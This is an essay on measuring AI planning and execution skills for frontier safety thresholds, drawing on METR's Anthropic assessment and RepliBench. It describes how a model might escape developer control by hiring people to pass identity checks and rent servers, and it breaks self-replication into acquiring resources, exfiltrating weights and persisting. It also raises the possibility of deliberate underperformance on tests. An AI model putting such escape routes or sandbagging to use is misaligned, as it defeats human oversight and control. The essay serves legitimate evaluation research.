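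Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage, given extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Another covers automated research and development (R&D), which Anthropic's models can reach in either of two ways:

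- They could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling would require multiplying it by about 81 in a year.

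Models that replaced a whole research staff would need to plan, delegate and integrate, but the policy doesn't mention these skills. Anthropic suggests it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. A particular planner score could be one of these thresholds.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels for accelerating AI research and for automating the work of Google's AI research teams. It also has levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. None of these levels is specifically about planning or delegation.

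The EU code's safety and security chapter, from July 2025, has a longer list of capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. It lists long-horizon planning and the ability to operate autonomously separately. The code also lists tendencies to collude or coordinate badly with other AI systems, so it treats work among several AIs more as a risk than as a skill to measure. Delegation isn't on the list, and a developer could presumably cover the planning item with one long end-to-end task.

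### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a developer so far. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes analyses of how much AI speeds up work and forecasts for a future model.

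The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

None of the published categories of evidence separates deciding what research to do from carrying it out. The interviews may have covered this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude was mainly planning research or doing what researchers asked.

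On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the automated R&D threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably didn't meet the threshold.

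METR had already questioned the timing of Anthropic's warnings. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI research could speed up a lot before full automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

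### Three routes to harm

Whether planner or executor competence would have given better warning depends on how the harm comes about.

An AI planner could direct other AIs or hired people. Suppose a model tries to run copies of itself outside its developer's control. It could pay one person to pass an identity check, another to rent servers, and a third to install software whose purpose they don't know. Each request may look ordinary even if nobody would agree to the whole project. The model would need little skill at execution, but it would need money, a way to contact people and good judgment about whom to trust. Executors can also be unreliable, ask awkward questions or report what they have seen.

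A human planner could instead direct AI executors. A criminal group might know how to organize a cyberattack but lack the programmers to carry it out. Here the danger depends mostly on how reliably the model completes subtasks when given adequate instructions. A model that would choose a hopeless plan on its own could still be very useful to such a group.

The same route can lead to rapid AI progress without any criminal intent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. Because training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so the boost to labor would have to be that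 factor squared, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

People may still have been doing most of the planning during this speedup. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude does not lead the company's research until mid-2027. If that is right, an executor test would have been a better early warning of the speedup than a planner test.

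On the third route, many copies of one model fill both roles. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many automated researchers could work in parallel, around the clock, for as long as computing power was available. The model needs both kinds of competence but doesn't have to persuade or pay anyone. However, every copy has the same gaps in competence. Anthropic's policy comes closest to covering this case, because the company's risk reports must include any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

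An overall score is most useful for the third question, provided the test lets the model direct copies of itself. It is much less useful for the other two, where someone else supplies either the planning or the execution. For example, models A and B score equally when tested alone but rank in opposite orders on the first two routes.

### Would separate scores give earlier warning?

An end-to-end test gives no warning until planning and execution are both fairly good. A planner might complete half of its 50-subtask projects with reliable executors but only 5% with today's executors. In the simple model, this means today's executors complete all 50 subtasks about 10% of the time, so they are about 95.5% reliable on each. If their error rate halves, overall success rises to 16%. If it halves again, success reaches 28%, although the planner hasn't improved.

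This matters because an assessment has to stay valid until the next one. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. At the recent pace of growth in time horizons, executors' error rates could halve once or twice between reports. A model that seemed safe when its developer tested it could become much more dangerous because another company released a better executor.

Opponents of separate scores can reply that a good end-to-end test should already include the best executors and scaffold available. The score then reflects what the system can do in practice, whereas perfect executors exist only in the laboratory. This is a strong argument for improving end-to-end tests. If the best system passes the threshold, safeguards should apply regardless of its component scores.

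The reply is weaker when the system fails. An assessor who tested Cursor's models with its first scaffold would have had little idea of what they could achieve with its second. Assessors also can't include executors that don't exist yet, but a planner test can at least show whether better executors would matter.

Developers must also increasingly decide whether they can rule out a capability. OpenAI recently announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. A low end-to-end score can help rule out danger from the system tested, but it doesn't set an upper limit on planning skill, so the planner may still be capable.

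### Could a planner score reassure falsely?

The speedup at Anthropic shows how a low planner score could mislead. An assessor who found Claude bad at choosing research might have concluded that research wouldn't accelerate much, even though its executors were already making human researchers far more productive. Unfamiliar executors, restrictive rules and other problems with planner tests can also lower scores, and a model might deliberately perform badly.

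One answer is to let a high planner score justify more testing or stronger safeguards, but never let a low one justify removing safeguards that the end-to-end result calls for. This would prevent the worst mistakes. But developers would have little reason to run the test voluntarily, since it could only add to their obligations, so outside assessors might have to run it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5.

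Even a careful planner test can't show how much planning people have handed over to AI. Chan and colleagues recommend combining ability tests with records from inside AI companies, such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and what permissions AI systems have. They also observe that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect generating and choosing research ideas. If researchers spend less time setting priorities while AI makes more of those decisions, a company may be moving from human planners to AI planners, regardless of the test scores.

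A more technical objection is that separate planner and executor scores may not predict the combined result, because the roles interact. In Dong and colleagues' office tasks, for example, multiplying the separate effects would have underestimated how well Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it filled both roles. This is a good reason to keep end-to-end tests, but it also supports measuring the parts. Without those measurements, nobody would have known that the roles interacted or which replacement mattered most.

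The objection about cost is harder to answer. Evaluators are already struggling to pay for harder tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recalls that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost around $100,000 to create. A full set of separate planner and executor scores for one model could easily cost more than that. METR might do more good by spending the money on longer end-to-end tasks.

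The best compromise is probably to test the roles separately only when the results could change a decision. If the end-to-end score is already above the threshold, the assessor can skip the planner test. If all the scores were far below the threshold last time and neither models nor scaffolds have changed much, a small check may be enough. Separate tests are most useful when a model does fairly badly alone but could soon have access to better executors, money to hire people or enough computing power to run many copies. Many internal models at the leading companies are in this position.

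### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

Assessors have split a dangerous ability into parts before. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four areas. A model would have to obtain money and other resources, copy its own weights (the files that contain a trained model), install itself on new computers and keep running there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test these abilities.

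The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest version of each. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but might soon if they improved in the weak areas or had human help.

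So the researchers used component scores to judge the whole, and the weakest components mattered most. A model that passed 15 of 20 families wasn't three quarters of the way to replicating. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means a success rate of about 7% per attempt. A model with that success rate that needed to complete one task from each of the four areas in sequence would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could try each task up to ten times before moving on, its chance would be about 6%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the model can notice a failed step and retry it, which component scores alone don't show.

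RepliBench also shows what assessors can miss when they divide up the ability themselves. The researchers decided that a model needed resources, weights, computers and persistence, and then tested those parts, so the benchmark resembles an executor test with a supplied plan. It provides less evidence about whether a model given only the goal would think of the same parts, put them in a workable order and notice when one had invalidated another. A planner might also arrange human help. A model that can't pass an identity check could hire someone who can, and its low score on that component would then no longer matter.

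These results are from early 2025 and don't describe current models. But they support testing components before models have the whole ability, because the scores showed which obstacles remained. An assessor who wants to add planning should test it as a separate component, rather than assume that a model that can do every part can also organize them.

### A battery of four runs

A practical assessment could give each model the same projects under four conditions:

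1. In the solo run, the model gets only the goal and works alone, as in METR's tests.
2. In the planner run, it divides the project and directs reliable executors, with a limit on the size of each subtask.
3. In the executor run, it gets a correct plan and completes the subtasks, while the tester combines them.
4. In the copies run, it directs copies of itself, with the same total budget as in the solo run.

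Each condition has precedents. SwarmBench and Incalmo tested planners with separate executors, Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, and Cursor used some models to direct copies of themselves. The proposal to use all four conditions on the same projects and interpret the results as below is an inference from those experiments and the simple model. It isn't an established protocol, and assessors would need to validate it before relying on it.

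The planner run is difficult for a leading model because no stronger model is available to act as its executor. Small subtasks and careful checking can partly make up for this. On METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 97% of half-hour subtasks but would have almost no chance of getting 500 of them right in a row. If a perfect checker allowed one retry for each failure, the chance would rise to 61%, and two retries would raise it to about 98%. Retries won't help with subtasks the model can never do, so the tester would need other executors for those.

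Forty projects under all four conditions would mean 160 runs. If each cost as much as Cursor's cheapest graded database, the total would be about $214,000 before paying anyone to check subtasks. Smaller projects would cost less, and an assessor could begin with the solo and copies runs, which need no outside executors. With only forty projects and success rates near 50%, two conditions would have to differ by about 22 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, although comparing results project by project could lower that threshold.

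The table gives likely interpretations when the solo score is low. "High" and "low" are relative to whatever success rate would worry the assessor.

| Planner run | Executor run | Copies run | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The model could become dangerous with better executors or hired people. |
| Low | High | Low | The model could be dangerous under a skilled human planner. |
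| High | High | High | Working alone hid the model's ability, perhaps because it lost track of long sessions. |
| High | High | Low | Handoffs between copies may be failing, or small losses in each role may add up. |
| Low | Low | High | The copies may be succeeding through repeated attempts, or one of the role tests may be faulty. |
| Low | Low | Low | Replacing one role probably isn't enough to make the model dangerous on these projects. |

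Scoring planning and execution separately is less urgent when a model scores high working alone, since it can already do the work without help. Runs that test it as part of a team could still show how much more the team might accomplish.

Different score patterns also call for different safeguards. If only the planner score is high, developers could restrict the model's access to money, outside workers and other AI models, and monitor what it delegates. If only the executor score is high, the main concern is people misusing the model, perhaps by splitting a project across several accounts so that no single conversation reveals the goal. If the model succeeds when working with copies of itself, it becomes more important to protect its weights and limit how much computing power it can use.

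The assessor can also check whether the scores are consistent. In the simple model, the solo score should equal the planner score multiplied by the executor score. If a model succeeds on 50% of projects as planner and 40% as executor, it should complete about 20% alone. A much higher solo score could mean that the same projects are easy in both roles, or that the model repairs its own bad plans as it works. A much lower score could mean that the model becomes less reliable in long sessions.

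A planner score well below the solo score would be especially suspicious, because a model that can plan and complete a project alone should usually do at least as well when others do the subtasks reliably. The model might be bad at writing instructions, or the limit on subtask size might be too strict. If the gap remained after the assessor had addressed both problems, deliberate underperformance would be a serious possibility.
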